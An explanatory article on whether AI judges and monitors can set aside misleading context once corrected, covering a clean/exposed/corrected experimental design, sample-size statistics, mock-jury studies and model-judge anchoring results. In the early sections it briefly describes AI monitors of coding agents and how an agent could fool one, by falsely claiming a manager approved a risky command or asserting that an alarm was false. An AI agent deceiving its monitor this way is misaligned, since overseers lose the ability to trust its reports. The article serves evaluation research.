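# Can an AI evaluator disregard misleading context after it has been corrected?

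## What it means to correct an evaluator, and how to measure what is left

An evaluator is a language model that judges something, such as a student's answer, a piece of code, or the conduct of another AI system. It may read something false before it gives its verdict, and someone may then try to correct the mistake. Suppose an evaluator has to grade an answer on a scale from 0 to 5, and the record it reads says that the same answer earlier scored 1. A later message explains that the 1 was an error, because a clerk had copied it from a different answer. The evaluator then gives a 3. The answer may deserve a 3, or the evaluator might have given it a 4 if it had never seen the 1. The grade is the same in either case, so it takes an experiment to find out whether the 1 still influenced the evaluator.

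Many evaluators are model judges, which grade outputs. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) covers their design and reliability. Old scores can easily reach a judge through a tag on a revised draft, a label from an earlier stage of the pipeline, or the judge's own verdict from a previous round, as Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues describe in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026). Other evaluators are monitors, which watch another system for bad behaviour. Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that a model at OpenAI reviews the tool use and internal reasoning of the company's coding agents after each session and sends suspicious cases to people. A model-based reviewer is now one of several layers in that system, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Monitors can also read false claims, such as an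 agent's assurance that a manager approved a risky command.

An evaluator's context is all the text the model has before it when it answers, including its own earlier replies. According to *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, each message and reply is normally added to the context, and earlier turns are kept in full. A correction is one more message, so the context then holds the false statement, the correction and quite possibly a verdict that the evaluator gave in between. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) contrasts this with a program for logical inference, which removes the withdrawn premise and works out the consequences again from what remains. A language model still has the withdrawn words in its context and has to avoid using them, and nothing guarantees that it will reconsider the remaining evidence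 afresh.

### Withdrawing, denying, ignoring and deleting

People use the word "correction" for at least four different acts, and a good judge would respond differently to each.

A retraction is a later message that withdraws earlier information without necessarily saying that the opposite is true. For example, "The score of 1 was entered by mistake" removes a reason for a low grade but gives no reason for a high one. In the logic of belief change, this is called contraction, as distinct from revision, which adds a new belief and gives up any old ones that conflict with it. Park and colleagues write the initial evidence as E₀ and the withdrawn part as R. The ideal judge then answers from E₁, which is E₀ without R. If the answer is poor on its own merits, its grade should stay low even after the score is withdrawn.

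Asserting the opposite is a stronger correction because it replaces one piece of evidence with another. After reading "The answer scored 5, not 1", an ideal judge that treats earlier scores as evidence should give a somewhat higher score than if it had seen no score at all. It should therefore be compared with a judge that saw only the 5. Comparing it with a judge that saw no score would make a sensible response look like an overcorrection, meaning a correction that pushes the judgement too far.

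An instruction to disregard is an order not to use some information, which may still be true. A school that wants an independent second opinion might tell the second examiner to ignore the first mark, without suggesting that the mark was wrong. An ideal judge would then give the grade it would have given without seeing the mark, even though the instruction gives no reason to doubt that the mark is genuine. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that earlier scores sometimes help human raters calibrate their own, so a judge that ignores them perfectly may be more independent but less accurate.

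Deletion removes the misleading text from the judge's context, so the judge doesn't have to ignore it. Anthropic, for example, lets developers clear old tool results from a long conversation. Developers can also get a fresh judgement by starting a new model call whose context never contained the misleading material.

Real prompts often combine these corrections. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested separate prompts for ignoring, retracting and deleting a user's false claim, but in the retraction prompt the user both admits the mistake and asks the model to ignore it. A result from that prompt does not show whether the admission or the request produced it.

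A retraction is itself a claim, so its source matters. If the message that "the 1 was an error" comes from whoever wrote the answer, a careful judge should question it. A monitor that accepted every retraction would be easy to fool, since an agent could write that the alarm about its last command was false. Shnaidman recommends that systems keep users' claims in the conversation history but not treat them as factual support until something independent verifies them. The same caution applies when a user says an earlier claim was wrong.

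### The three-arm test

To find out how much a correction leaves behind, an experimenter puts the same items before the evaluator under three conditions. In the clean arm the evaluator never sees the misleading material. In the exposed arm it sees the material and nothing contradicts it. In the corrected arm it sees the material and then the correction. Residual influence is the difference between the corrected arm and the clean arm. Dividing it by the effect that the material had in the first place gives the share of the damage that survived:

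residual share = (corrected − clean) / (exposed − clean)

In an invented example on a ten-point scale, the judge gives a set of answers an average of 7.0 in the clean arm, 5.0 after reading a false low score, and 6.4 after the correction. The residual share is (6.4 − 7.0) / (5.0 − 7.0), or −0.6 / −2.0, which is 30%. The correction restored 1.4 of the 2.0 lost points and left 0.6. The share is zero if the average returns to its clean-arm value, 100% if the correction has no effect, and negative if the judge overcorrects.

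Whether 30% is a fault depends on how believable the retraction was. Suppose the right grade is 7.0 if the low score was an error and 5.0 if it was genuine. A judge that assigns the retraction a 70% probability of being true, and weights the two grades accordingly, reaches the same 6.4 by sound reasoning (0.7 × 7.0 + 0.3 × 5.0 = 6.4). The experiment therefore has to leave no good reason to doubt the retraction, for instance by having the system's operator issue it and explain how the error came about. An instruction to disregard the score avoids this problem because it makes no claim about whether the score was genuine.

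Shnaidman's experiments have all three arms, so the shares can be calculated from them. The models answered multiple-choice questions rather than grading, and they are small open-weight models well behind today's best, so the results are more useful for illustrating the method than for predicting how a current judge would behave. In the exposed arm, a user argued for a fixed wrong answer in three increasingly insistent messages. In the corrected arm, the user then asked the model to reset the conversation and ignore that preference. The table gives the average probability that each model placed on the wrong answer. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro contains harder questions from many academic fields.

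| Model and question set | Clean | Exposed | Corrected | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.096 | 0.926 | 0.107 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.081 | 0.971 | 0.343 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 0.084 | 0.957 | 0.356 | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.915 | 0.750 | 80% |

So the same model, given the same correction, can recover almost completely on one set of questions and keep more than a quarter of the damage on another. Models can also overcorrect. Llama-3.1-8B ended 0.058 below its clean probability on TruthfulQA, which puts the share of damage remaining at about −8%.

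The clean column is needed because a model may choose some wrong answers even when no user has pushed for them. Without it, an experimenter would attribute all of the 0.343 in the second row to the user's messages, although 0.081 of it was present before any were added. However, comparing the three arms can't isolate which part of the conversation influences the model. Shnaidman's conversations also contained the model's replies under pressure, and some of the residue may come from the model's tendency to stay consistent with itself.

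The residual share means little when the false score barely changes the judge's score, because the denominator is then close to zero. A judge whose score drops by 0.1 on exposure and stays 0.05 low after the correction has a residual share of 50%, even though the remaining effect is too small to matter. Results should therefore include the plain difference as well as the percentage.

### The clean arm needs the warning too

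Unlike the clean arm, the corrected arm contains both the misleading material and the text of the correction. The correction alone may affect the judge's verdict. A sentence such as "disregard any earlier scores" might suggest that somebody found the earlier marking too harsh, or make the judge attend more closely to the grading criteria.

Suppose the clean arm in the invented example gets the same warning, even though it has no earlier score to disregard, and its average rises from 7.0 to 7.3. The judge in the corrected arm also read the warning, so a full correction would have brought its average to 7.3. It reached only 6.4, so the shortfall is 0.9 rather than 0.6, and the residual share is 45% of the original 2.0-point damage. The first calculation was too low because it counted as part of the correction's effect 0.3 points that the warning would have added to any answer, even one with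 no false score attached.

A warning to disregard earlier context can change an evaluator's scores even when there is nothing to disregard. On one summarisation task, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a warning to disregard earlier scores raised a judge's average from 4.245 to 4.500 on a five-point scale when the prompt contained no earlier score. But when Shnaidman put the request to reset into conversations with no pressure to forget, the average probability of the wrong answer barely changed, from 0.101 to 0.099. Since the effect can be large or negligible, the experimenter has to measure it each time. A three-arm test therefore in effect needs a fourth arm, so that the clean prompt is run both with and without the warning.

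The wording of the warning can spoil this control. If it reads "the earlier score of 1 was an error", adding it to the clean arm introduces the number that arm is supposed to lack. Mentioning an answer can make it more likely even when the mention rejects it. In another of Shnaidman's conditions, an earlier message mentioned the wrong answer only to call it unsupported or incorrect, and the model acknowledged this, but the probability of that answer still rose from 0.101 to 0.173. A warning that leaves out the value is safer. Where the value has to appear, the experimenter can attach it to something else, as *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) does. In its test items, a meeting is on Thursday and the day is then corrected to Monday, while in the control a dinner is on Thursday. Both contain the word "Thursday", so any extra bias towards Thursday comes from the overridden statement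 and not from the word's presence.

### Averages that recover while verdicts do not

Even with good controls, a residual share of zero describes only the average. If the correction leads a judge to fail ten good answers and pass ten bad ones, twenty verdicts are wrong but the pass rate is unchanged.

In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models that read both text and images to label a phrase in a sentence as figurative or literal. They set a picture beside the sentence and told the models to decide from the sentence alone. Adding the picture changed about 20% of the labels, but agreement with human annotators barely changed. It was 54.4% without a picture and 53.7% or 54.7% with one, depending on which reading the picture showed. None of the label changes was justified, because every picture was irrelevant by design.

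The best row of the table above has the same defect. Only 1% of the damage remained for Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, but 10.2% of its answers went from right in the clean arm to wrong in the corrected arm, and 6.8% went from wrong to right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models that were shrunk to make them cheaper to run. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the shrunken model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, the two still differed on individual questions.

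Even if a monitor's errors cancel out in the total, flagging a harmless session does not make up for missing an attack. A test of recovery should therefore count the flips in each direction. It also needs a baseline for how many labels would flip anyway. When Omar and colleagues left the picture in place and deleted only the paragraph telling the models to ignore it, 11.6% of the labels changed. Some of the flips in any corrected arm will likewise come from the model's ordinary sensitivity to its prompt.

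### Why "no significant difference" does not show recovery

The other mistake is to conclude that a correction worked because a small sample shows no significant difference. If a judge passes 80 of 100 cases in the clean arm and 72 of 100 in the corrected arm, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 20 points to a gain of about 4. The interval includes zero, so a standard test finds no significant difference, but the data are just as compatible with a loss of 15 points. As *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains, such a result can occur because the two arms are equal or because the sample is too small to detect a difference. The remedy is to declare in advance the largest difference that would count as "the same", and then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin.

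Shnaidman set tolerances, including a maximum gap of 0.025 in the probability of the wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B's gap on TruthfulQA was 0.011, which meets that tolerance. But the 95% interval runs from −0.016 to 0.038, so 500 questions were too few to establish that the true gap is within the tolerance.

How many cases would be enough? For a pass rate p, a single verdict has a variance of p(1 − p), and the difference between two separate groups of n cases has a variance of 2p(1 − p)/n. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. At a pass rate of 80%, holding that distance to 3 percentage points requires

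n = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,370 cases per arm.

Precision of 1 point requires nine times as many cases, about 12,300. For a margin of 3 points, 1,370 is a minimum, because an interval that extends 3 points each way fits inside that margin only if the observed difference is exactly zero. Singh gives a planning formula for an equivalence test, which by convention uses a 90% interval. For an 80% chance of success when there is truly no difference, the formula gives about 2,200 cases per arm. That still looks too low, because the interval has to stay inside the margin at both ends, and by the usual approximation it does so only about 60% of the time with 2,200 cases per arm. Reaching 80% would require about 3,050.

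Far fewer items are needed if every item appears in every arm. The number then depends on how often the verdict on an item changes between arms, as Singh shows, not on how varied the items are. If 10% of verdicts change, about equally in each direction, 430 items are enough to estimate the difference to within 3 points. If 17% change, as Qwen2.5-7B's answers did on TruthfulQA, it takes about 730. This design suits models, because a new call carries no memory of the last one, but not people, who could guess the study's purpose by comparing versions. For that reason, Omar and colleagues let the models label every version of each sentence but showed each human annotator only one.

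## Jurors and judges told to disregard evidence

Courts were telling jurors and judges to disregard evidence long before language models were used as evaluators, and psychologists have tested such instructions on people since the 1950s. The rules of evidence keep some information from the people who decide a case, either because it would mislead them or because the law protects something else, such as a client's private talks with a lawyer. In the United States, judges settle much of this before the trial, so jurors never encounter the excluded material. Some of it gets through anyway, for example when a witness mentions that the defendant has been to prison. The opposing lawyer can then object, ask the judge to strike the remark from the record, ask for an instruction that the jury disregard it, or ask for a mistrial, after which the case starts again before people who have not heard the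 remark. Courts avoid mistrials because they are expensive (Sandberg, Neal and O’Hara, 2024, *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*), so the instruction is the usual remedy. The need for one is common, since 77.5% of the 138 attorneys surveyed by McCowan (2022), in *Moral Foundations and Prejudicial Evidence*, had come across prejudicial evidence in their own cases.

Appeal courts presume that jurors told to disregard evidence decide as if they had never heard it, but few lawyers believe this. *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (Sklansky, 2013) collects scornful comments by judges, including Justice Robert Jackson's remark that all practising lawyers know the presumption to be "unmitigated fiction". The US Supreme Court makes exceptions to it. The Court does not trust jurors to ignore a confession found to be involuntary, or to consider one defendant's confession against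 that defendant but not against a co-defendant.

Researchers test the presumption with mock trials. They write a case that could go either way, recruit students or members of the public as jurors, and randomly assign each juror to one version of it. Jurors in the clean arm never hear the disputed evidence, those in the exposed arm hear it and may use it, and those in the corrected arm hear it but are told by the judge to disregard it. In most experiments, each juror then gives a verdict without group discussion, and the researchers compare conviction rates between the arms.

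### How much an instruction removes, and whether the reason matters

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts towards the side it favoured, and an instruction to disregard it did not fully remove this effect. In a passage that Sklansky quotes, Steblay and colleagues describe the remaining effect as small but "quite robust".

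How much influence the excluded evidence kept depended on what the judge said. Prosecution evidence kept more influence when the judge gave no reason for excluding it, or said that the police had obtained it illegally, than when the judge called it unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant to the case. However, these comparisons are between studies that also differed in their cases, jurors and strength of evidence. A better test would change only the judge's reason.

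*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) describes a 1997 experiment in which Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers tested whether mock jurors would disregard evidence when told to. College students read a summary of the trial of a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a male neighbour. The case against him was weak, and 24% of the students who read only this summary convicted him. Three other groups also read incriminating statements he had made to a friend in a phone call that the police had taped. In one group, the judge allowed the tape over the defence's objection, and 79% convicted. In the other two, the judge upheld the objection and told the jurors to disregard the tape. When the reason was that the police had recorded the call without a warrant, 55% convicted. When the reason was that the recording was too inaudible to determine what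 the men had said, 24% convicted, the same share as in the group that never knew about the tape.

If jurors could not put incriminating words out of their minds, the reason for the exclusion should have made no difference. At least some of the students who convicted on the illegal tape were therefore probably unwilling to ignore it, though they may also have been unable to. Excluding the tape as inaudible was a retraction, since it removed the grounds for thinking that the defendant had said those things, and a juror who accepted it had no belief left to set aside. Excluding the tape for lack of a warrant left the confession as credible as before. The experiment shows that people can drop evidence they have stopped believing, which is a different skill from ignoring evidence they still believe.

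Even a plain retraction may only partly work. In a 1994 experiment by Jonathan Golding and Jerry Hauselt, which Wistrich and colleagues also describe, students rated how nice a teaching assistant was on a ten-point scale. The average rating was 9.33 among students who had heard nothing against her and 6.58 among those who had heard unflattering gossip. When the gossip's source added that she probably shouldn't have told them, the average was 6.71, so about 95% of the gossip's effect remained. When she said instead that she had mixed the assistant up with someone else, the average rose to 8.09, and 45% of the effect remained. Legal explanations can also make an instruction to disregard evidence less effective. According to Sklansky's summary of a 1995 study by Kerri Pickel, mock jurors disregarded a defendant's earlier conviction only when the judge did not explain the legal ground for excluding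 it.

A larger recent experiment, *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024), tested four kinds of instruction. It recruited 1,432 people in the United States to judge a man accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. The forbidden evidence was again a warrantless phone tap, on which he admitted the theft. The judge simply told one group to disregard it. The judge explained to a second group that the tap violated the defendant's constitutional rights, and warned a third that ignoring such information is hard and asked for a special effort. A fourth group could earn a 50-cent bonus for giving the same verdict as most of the people who had never heard the tape.

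The table shows these results alongside those of Kassin and Sommers. The conviction rates for the study by Engel and colleagues are calculated from the odds they report.

| Experiment and instruction | Clean | Exposed | Corrected | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kassin and Sommers: tape inaudible | 24% | 79% | 24% | 0% |
| Kassin and Sommers: tape illegal | 24% | 79% | 55% | 56% |
| Engel and colleagues: plain order | 56% | 94% | 82% | about 70% |
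| Engel and colleagues: rights explained | 56% | 94% | 83% | about 70% |
| Engel and colleagues: request for effort | 56% | 94% | 75% | about 50% |
| Engel and colleagues: bonus | 56% | 94% | 75% | about 50% |

Explaining the constitutional violation worked no better than a bare order, which fits the earlier finding that jurors see illegality as a weak reason to disregard evidence. All four instructions lowered conviction rates but left them well above the rate in the clean arm. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain. Engel and colleagues recruited the clean, exposed and corrected arms in separate waves, so part of each gap may come from differences between participants. In Kassin and Sommers's exposed arm, the judge publicly overruled an objection to the tape. If that made the tape seem more important, it inflated the tape's measured effect and made the share that survived correction look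 smaller.

### Sitting judges

Judges might be better than jurors at disregarding inadmissible evidence, because they know why the exclusionary rules exist and apply them every week. American law relies on judges to do this whenever they try a case without a jury, since the same judge then rules on the evidence and decides the outcome.

Wistrich and colleagues tested 265 sitting judges at five judicial conferences with seven written scenarios. Some judges learned the inadmissible fact and others did not. In five scenarios Wistrich and colleagues found that the fact influenced the decision:

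- In a settlement conference, a party had disclosed how much money it was demanding. The law keeps such demands out of the trial so that people can negotiate freely. A demand can also act as an anchor, a number that pulls a later estimate towards it.
- The judges learned of a conversation that attorney-client privilege protected.
- They learned about the sexual history of a woman who said she had been raped. As McCowan notes, such evidence tends to move decisions in the defendant's favour.
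- A plaintiff, the person bringing a civil suit, had earlier criminal convictions.
- The government had promised not to rely on certain information when a defendant came to be sentenced, and the judge knew the information.

These facts influenced judges even after a reminder that they were inadmissible, and even when the judges had made that ruling themselves.

In the other two scenarios, the judges did ignore what they knew. In one, the police had violated a suspect's right to a lawyer to obtain a statement. A blog post on the research, *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), reports conviction rates of 17.7% among judges who did not know of the statement and 20.7% among those who did. The difference is not statistically significant, but this is limited evidence that the statement had no effect. Even if all 265 judges had answered this scenario,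 half in each arm, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6 points fewer convictions to about 12 points more among judges who knew of the statement.

In the remaining scenario, judges decided whether the police had had probable cause for a search, meaning good enough grounds to carry it out. Some judges already knew what the search had found, but their rulings did not reflect it. Jurors did worse on a related task. In a study by Jonathan Casper, reported in *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1988), jurors considered lawsuits against the police over illegal searches. They awarded punitive damages 52% of the time when the search had turned up wrongdoing, and more than 65% of the time when it had found nothing or they did not know the result. The contrast may owe as much to the question as to legal training, since the judges had to rule on a legal standard and the jurors had to decide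 whether to punish the police.

Wistrich and colleagues point out that both successes directly involved constitutional rights. Judges may care more about rules that protect those rights, or the law may give them a more practised way of reasoning about such rules. The results do not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the researchers' main recommendation is that the judge who supervises settlement talks should not go on to decide the case, so that the person deciding it never learns the demand.

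### Why forbidden evidence keeps its influence

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that trying to suppress a thought makes it more likely to return. To avoid a thought, a person has to keep checking whether it has come back, and checking requires keeping the thought easy to recall. In his best-known experiment, Wegner and colleagues told students not to think of a white bear. The students reported thinking of one more than once a minute, and thought of it more often afterwards, when they were free to think of anything. The theory predicts a stronger effect when the mind is busy, as a juror's is. Sandberg and colleagues cite an experiment that gives this some support. On a Stroop task, which measures how far a word's meaning interferes with naming the colour it is printed in, jurors under a heavier mental load responded more strongly to inadmissible evidence.

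Wegner's theory may explain why forbidden evidence keeps coming to mind, but it doesn't explain why that evidence changes the verdict. Jurors can remember evidence without giving it weight. Those told about the inaudible tape presumably remembered it, yet they convicted no more often than jurors who had never heard of it.

Another possible explanation is reactance, the theory that people who feel someone is restricting their freedom try to restore it. A juror told to ignore a fact may therefore pay it more attention. In a 1959 report on thirty mock juries in a car accident case, juries that heard the driver was uninsured awarded an average of $33,000, and those that heard he was insured awarded $37,000. When the judge told juries to disregard the insurance, the average was $46,000. Each group had only about ten juries, so chance could account for much of the difference. A 1977 study by Sharon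 Wolf and David Montgomery fits the theory more closely, because jurors ignored police testimony when the judge merely ruled it inadmissible, but used it when the judge also admonished them to ignore it. Reactance cannot fully explain the effect, however, because evidence also influenced the judges who had excluded it themselves, without anyone ordering them to ignore it.

Jurors may also use forbidden evidence on purpose because they want the right result. For example, acquitting a man who confessed on tape can seem unjust if the only reason is that the police lacked a warrant. Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981), in *Inadmissible Evidence and Juror Verdicts*, showed 288 mock jurors a videotaped trial. Inadmissible evidence in the defendant's favour lowered convictions, but inadmissible evidence against him did not detectably raise them. If jurors were generally unable to ignore information,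 both kinds of evidence should have affected verdicts. The difference therefore suggests that jurors chose what to use and were more willing to break the rule to acquit than to convict. It could also mean that the inadmissible prosecution evidence was less persuasive. Convictions also did not change when the judge stressed accuracy instead of the defendant's rights, which is hard to explain if jurors' use of evidence depends on what they are trying to achieve.

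Sklansky reports that in a 1994 experiment by Jeffrey Kerwin and David Shaffer, jurors who deliberated changed their verdicts after being instructed to disregard evidence, but did not change their beliefs about guilt. They could follow the instruction while still believing the defendant was guilty.

Jurors who are willing to disregard evidence can still be influenced by it. Kassin and Sukel (1997), in *Coerced Confessions and the Jury*, had students read about a murder trial with either no confession or one that interrogators had obtained under high or low pressure. According to The Jury Expert, a publication on trial research, jurors who thought the confession less voluntary and believed it had not affected them still convicted more often than jurors who had read no confession. Either they did not notice its effect or they did not want to admit it.

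Engel and colleagues offered jurors a bonus to decide as though they had not heard the tape, and about half of the tape's effect survived. The bonus went to anyone who matched the majority of the unexposed jurors. Since 56% of those had convicted, a juror who predicted the majority perfectly would have voted guilty. The bonus therefore did not reward a return to the unexposed jurors' conviction rate, so the result is weak evidence about whether the remaining effect was beyond the jurors' control.

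Making jurors suspicious of why evidence was presented has produced some of the most complete recoveries from its influence. Steven Fein, Allison McCloskey and Thomas Tomlinson reported two experiments in 1997, which Sandberg and colleagues summarise. In one, jurors read incriminating newspaper coverage along with an article in which the defence lawyer questioned why the press had printed it. In the other, the lawyer objected to inadmissible testimony by questioning the prosecutor's motives for introducing it. In both, convictions fell to about the rate among jurors who had never seen or heard the evidence, which an ordinary instruction to disregard it did not achieve. Suspicion gives jurors their own reason to discount the evidence, so they don't have to suppress a fact they accept or obey an order they resent. But attacking the prosecutor's motives might win acquittals even in a trial with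 no inadmissible evidence, in which case the match with jurors who never heard the testimony would be partly a coincidence. A trial judge also cannot make such an accusation, because judges have to appear impartial.

### The case that the failure is overstated

Sklansky argues that lawyers and psychologists have been too quick to call instructions to disregard evidence useless. Judges ask jurors only to disregard a remark, not to forget it, which nobody can do on command. All legal reasoning depends on people's ability to base a decision on some facts and leave others out. An instruction can also be worth giving even if it works imperfectly, as every other part of a trial does.

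Sceptics often answer that jurors build evidence into a story rather than adding it up piece by piece, and that the story then affects how they interpret everything else. On their view, disregarding one item would mean reconstructing the story jurors would have built without it. Sklansky accepts that jurors think this way but doubts that it prevents them from disregarding evidence. Jurors revise their stories throughout a trial as new witnesses contradict earlier ones, and he sees no reason why they could not drop an item in the same way.

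He then reviews 33 published experiments on mock jurors. The instruction worked in some, failed in others and backfired in a few, and hardly any specific result has been replicated. He finds several flaws that bias the experiments against the instructions. Some had no exposed arm (jurors who heard the evidence and were not told to disregard it), so they could show that a correction was incomplete but not whether it had helped. Most did not let jurors deliberate, and those that did were more likely to find that instructions worked, perhaps because jurors remind one another to leave the evidence out. Some researchers treated a non-significant effect of the instruction as proof that it had none. Some instructions also made little sense. In the Wolf and Montgomery study, the objection was that a police stakeout "did not legally extend" to what the officer had seen of the defendant, so the jurors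 who ignored the judge may have been reacting to the silly reason rather than to being given an order.

Sklansky also suspects that journals and researchers have favoured results that embarrass the courts. This part of his argument is more speculative, though he shows that later authors repeatedly misreported an early London study in which an instruction had worked completely.

Much of the dispute is about which comparison to make. Sklansky asks whether jurors do better with the instruction than without it, which means comparing the corrected arm with the exposed arm. Appeal courts presume that the instruction restores the verdict jurors would have reached without the evidence, and testing that requires comparing the corrected arm with the clean arm. Steblay and colleagues' results support both Sklansky's claim that instructions help and the sceptics' claim that they fall short. Sklansky's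 point about deliberation is the strongest reason to expect real juries to do better than these experiments suggest, but only four of the tests in the meta-analysis measured verdicts after deliberation. The results from jurors who decided alone are the closer comparison for an AI evaluator that works without colleagues who could object.

### A package of four interventions

Sandberg and colleagues tried to make the instruction to disregard evidence more effective by adding four things. In their case, the defendant had shot a man in a bar fight and claimed self-defence, and the inadmissible evidence was an old conviction. At the start, jurors promised to disregard any inadmissible evidence and gave advice that might help future jurors do so. Later, the judge explained why the conviction was inadmissible, and the defence lawyer questioned the prosecution's motives for raising it.

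In the first study, 322 jurors all received the standard instruction, and each was assigned to one of the sixteen possible combinations of the four additions. None of the additions had a significant effect alone. Sandberg and colleagues report that 48% of jurors acquitted with none of the additions and 60% with all four. They chose the full package because the interaction of all four was significant (p = 0.03), but this is weak evidence for it. They tested fifteen effects without correcting for multiple tests, and if none of the effects were real, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 54%. The interaction also doesn't show that the full package works better than the standard instruction alone. Their coding treats each addition as positive when present and negative when absent, and the product of four negatives is positive, so the interaction term raises predicted acquittals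 equally for jurors who received all four additions and jurors who received none. The effects that do distinguish those two groups add up to a difference of only about five percentage points.

The second study was a direct comparison of four arms with 624 new jurors.

| Arm | Jurors | Convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Never exposed | 161 | 43.5% |
| Exposed, no objection | 152 | 44.7% |
| Exposed, judge's instruction | 155 | 46.5% |
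| Exposed, instruction and package | 156 | 37.2% |

The overall test found no significant difference among the arms (p = 0.371). The planned comparison between the package and the bare instruction gave p = 0.049 on a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction, and p = 0.098 on the ordinary two-tailed test. Sandberg and colleagues describe jurors with the bare instruction as 1.47 times more likely to convict, but 1.47 is an odds ratio. The conviction rate was 1.25 times as high.

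The package lowered the conviction rate to 6.3 percentage points below the never-exposed group's. The 95% interval runs from 17 points below to about 4 points above, so the trial establishes neither an overcorrection nor a return to the never-exposed group's rate. Hearing about the old conviction had raised the rate by only 1.2 points, which left almost nothing to correct, so the package's residual share of about −500% means little. Engel and colleagues had the same difficulty, because earlier convictions did not raise guilty verdicts in any of the five versions they tried.

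The package included a closing speech in which the defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had raised the old conviction because its case was so weak. That argument for acquittal might persuade even a juror whom the conviction had not influenced. Engel and colleagues saw a hint of a similar effect. When they asked jurors to make an effort to neutralise a past conviction that had not affected verdicts, the conviction rate was about 40%, against 56% in the clean arm, although the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Kapetanovic and colleagues' model judge likewise gave higher scores when warned about earlier scores it had not been shown. To tell whether the package removed the old conviction's influence or simply pushed jurors towards acquittal, Sandberg and colleagues would have needed a fifth arm, in which jurors heard the promises, the warnings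 and the lawyer's attack on the prosecution's case but never learned of the old conviction.

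## Model judges told to disregard context

Sandberg and colleagues did not include an arm in which the judge gets the warning but has nothing to disregard. With a model judge, adding this arm takes only a few hundred more calls. Kapetanovic and colleagues included it when they tested a warning that seemed to partly reduce the effect of the misleading context, and the comparison showed that the warning had not reduced it.

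### The pull of a random earlier score

Their main experiment measured how much an earlier score changes a judge's grade when the judge has received no warning. They had GPT-5.2 write twenty middling to good answers, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight other models graded each answer from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In the clean arm, the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the grading criteria. In another arm, they added a note that the answer was a revision. In the exposed arm, they also added an attempt number and a "prior score" drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99.

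Each model graded every answer 100 times in each arm at each of four randomness levels, producing 185,271 valid scores from 192,000 attempts. The table shows how much the exposed arm differed from the clean arm in average score and in the percentage of gradings that reached the pass mark.

| Model | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
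| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

For seven of the eight models, the whole interval lies below zero, though only just for two of them. Scores fell by an average of 0.05 for code review and by 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three kinds of task.

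The judges were not told that the earlier scores were random, so some of this may have been a reasonable response to what looked like a second opinion. But a judge that treats an earlier score as evidence should lower its own grade more after a 1.0 than after a 3.9. GPT-4.1 did not do this on one creative-writing text, which Kapetanovic and colleagues chose for closer study because the effect was strong. Its average score fell from 5.00 in the clean arm to 4.36 in the exposed arm. The probability that its score began with the digit 4 rose from 7% to almost 100%, whether the earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9.

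All four of those scores were below the pass mark, so the judge may have reacted to the news that the answer had failed before rather than to the number itself. The attempt number may also have contributed, since no condition included it without a score. Llama-3.2-3B only partly reproduced the flat response, and on a summarisation text GPT-4.1's grades rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score.

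### A warning that raised every score

Kapetanovic and colleagues used that summarisation text to test the warning. They told GPT-4.1 to grade on the criteria alone and to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes, which were there for tracking purposes. They also tried asking the judge to analyse the answer step by step, one criterion at a time. For each version of the prompt, they made 100 clean calls and 400 exposed calls, 100 at each earlier score (1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9).

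| Prompt | Clean | Exposed | Shift | Change in grade per point of earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 |

If the researchers had run the clean arm only without the warning, the warning would seem to have removed about half the effect of the exposure. The warned judge gave the exposed answer 4.043, which is closer to the clean score of 4.245 than the unwarned judge's 3.817. The residual share would be (4.043 − 4.245) / (3.817 − 4.245), or 47%.

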